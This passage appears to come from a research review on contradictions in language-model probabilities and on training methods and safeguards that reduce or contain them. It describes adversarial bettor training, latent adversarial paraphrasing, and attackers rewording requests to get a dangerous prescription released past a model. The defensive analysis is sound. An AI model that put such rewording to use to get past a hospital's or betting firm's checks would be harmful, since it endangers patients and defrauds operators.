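Only the bettor reduced the contradictions between formats. For negation, the truth term alone already reduced contradictions considerably, since it specifies the right answer for both a statement and its negation. Accuracy did not fall. Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion, one missed it very narrowly, and one was clearly worse.

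Training on the task alone made the model more accurate but less coherent. Even on chains of comparisons, the mean profit from betting against the model rose from 0.0036 to 0.020. Operators who fine-tune a model on their own data may therefore be adding contradictions without knowing it. When training included the bettor, the mean profit on these chains fell to 0.0015, although none of the training bets had involved them.

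The remaining profit across formats is large for some uses. The mean of 0.041 corresponds to answers about 8 percentage points apart, and some pairs were further apart than that. The hospital with a 2% cut-off could accept a fall of only 1 point.

Calculating the bettor's profit exactly requires a list of which statements are related. In a third experiment, a small neural network had to find the good bets itself. It divided its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys, which paired unrelated statements and could never guarantee a profit. Its only inputs were the prices and surface features, such as negation words and shared vocabulary. It learned to put 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about half. The model that trained against it ended with about the same incoherence as before, but got only 74% of the chain questions right, with wide differences between runs.

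Results were unstable when Dragonevskiy applied the same settings to a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The negation profit fell to zero in four runs, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just missing his target. One run collapsed to 51% on factual questions, and another narrowly failed the stability test. He then did two runs with a smaller λ and two with a larger μ. None of them collapsed, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. The results do suggest that each new model will need its own settings, which will take several rounds of training to find.

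The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion parameters. The profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy rose. To test whether the model had merely learned a phrase, Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian words for "it is not the case that" with "it is false that", which had not appeared in training. The median profit from negation rose from almost zero to 0.0052, still far below the 0.126 of a model trained without the bettor. So most of the improvement remained with the new wording, and a small part depended on the exact words.

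To use either method, the operator needs access to the model's weights and a set of statements already known to be true or false. Companies that only rent a model through its provider can't use either method unless the provider offers it.

### Other kinds of training

Training can reduce incoherence even when that isn't the goal. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for forecasting real outcomes well and found fewer violations on the checks by Paleka and colleagues. He also cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who trained models so that their current forecasts agreed better with their later ones.

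Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty, while a second model writes new questions based on where the first has failed. Each question would appear in several wordings, so that contradictions between the wordings are penalized too. Calculating the profit takes little compute when the list of outcomes is short. Andrews and Sarkar add that, because the calculation is exact, it may give a steadier training signal than a reward that another model estimates, but neither paper tests the idea.

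Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, trained models against bad paraphrases without writing any. They first compared the internal representations that Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open model from Meta, formed of 100 requests and ten paraphrases of each. The paraphrase that led to the worst response tended to be further from the original than the paraphrases were from each other, but this distance correlated only weakly (0.36) with the loss of quality.

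The training method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, uses this distance. It first searches for the largest change to the model's internal numbers that barely affects how well the model predicts the correct response. It then trains the model to respond well despite this change, which stands in for a harmful paraphrase. All the extra computation happens during training, so users don't wait longer for an answer.

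Fu and Barez then judged each model by its worst response to the different wordings of a request, a rare test of the worst case. That response beat one from GPT-4 0.5 to 4 percentage points more often than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is small and concerns the quality of written responses, so we don't know whether the method would also bring probabilities closer together. The test also used only ten paraphrases, far fewer than an attacker would typically try.

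Go programs show why the choice of test matters. Programs that play far better than any human in ordinary games still lose to simple strategies that researchers designed against them, as Fluri and colleagues point out. Some researchers found these strategies by letting an attacking program play against its target. Others looked for board positions that a stronger player would regard as equivalent but the target rated differently.

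The same could happen to a model that has learned to resist one set of bets. Dragonevskiy tested his trained models on new content, but almost all of it came from the same templates as the training questions, and he leaves free text for later work. An operator who retrains a model would need to pay for a new search by testers who are free to use wordings that the training never included.

### Limiting what a contradiction is worth

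Joint questions, projection and adversarial training lower incoherence by changing the probabilities that a system uses. Most of the measures below leave the contradictions in place and only make them harder to exploit or less profitable.

**Fixed wording** comes closest to doing both. If the hospital's software converts drug names to standard codes, the model is as incoherent as before, but the system no longer acts on two different figures. The conversion can lose information, because a doctor's remark about an unusual dose may not fit the standard form. If another language model does the converting, attackers can try to mislead that model instead. And if the model answers the standard wording badly, everyone gets the same bad answer.

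**Query limits** reduce the number of wordings an attacker can try. Suppose each new wording has an independent 5% chance of getting a dangerous prescription released. An attacker then succeeds 14% of the time with three attempts, 64% with 20 and more than 99% with 100. A limit of three would hold the attacker's chance to 14%, but it would also block a clerk who had made several honest typing errors. It would not stop an attacker who had already found a successful wording on a separate copy of the model.

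The hospital could instead make the first refusal final. Once the software had held a prescription, every later version for the same patient and drug would go to the pharmacist, regardless of the model's output. Rewording after a refusal would then be useless, and honest users could still correct their mistakes. However, pharmacists would also have to review requests that were harmless once corrected.

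**Capped stakes** put a hard upper limit on a betting firm's losses, which no test of the model can do. If the firm trades at most 100 contracts of $1 on each event, its guaranteed loss on that event can't exceed $100, even if the model gives a probability of 0% under one wording and 100% under another. The firm doesn't need to know how bad the worst case is, but it does need to recognise when two questions concern the same event. It also needs an overall cap, because an attacker could otherwise take up to $100,000 across 1,000 separate events. The firm will lose honest customers who want to trade more than the caps allow.

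**Probability ranges** let a system state how unsure it is, and they protect a betting firm as a margin between its buying and selling prices does. Dragonevskiy points out that ranges, unlike single numbers, make it possible to tell honest ignorance from incoherence. Wide ranges express honest ignorance if a coherent set of probabilities fits inside them, but are incoherent if none does, however wide they are.

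A range from 0% to 100% is safe but gives the customer no information. Dragonevskiy plans to train the ranges with two opposing pressures. A score that rewards informative forecasts would narrow them, while bettors would penalize the model for ranges narrower than its knowledge justified. He conjectures that the two pressures would balance at the model's real uncertainty, but none of his experiments used ranges.

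**Abstention** means giving no answer when the range is too wide or when a check finds a profitable bet. How often a system would have to abstain depends on how much reasoning lies behind its answers. Dragonevskiy proves a limit on how quickly doubt can build up. Suppose a model is 99% sure of its starting point, each step of an argument uses one further premise with a probability of at least 99%, and the model's answers break the rule for each step by at most half a percentage point. The doubt about the conclusion after n steps is then at most

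0.01 + n × (0.01 + 0.005).

The guarantee allows up to 16% doubt after ten steps. A system that had to keep doubt below 5% could rely on the guarantee for only two steps, and would have to check longer arguments another way or give no answer.

**Human review** protects against contradictions that nobody has found yet, if the reviewer looks at the request itself and not just the model's number. It is also the most expensive measure on this list. If the hospital receives 1,000 prescriptions a day and each review takes five minutes, checking all of them takes about 83 hours of pharmacists' time a day, and the model saves no work. If only 50 of them involve drugs that can cause serious harm, reviewing those takes about four hours. An attacker could still reword the other 950 to get them released, but would gain much less.
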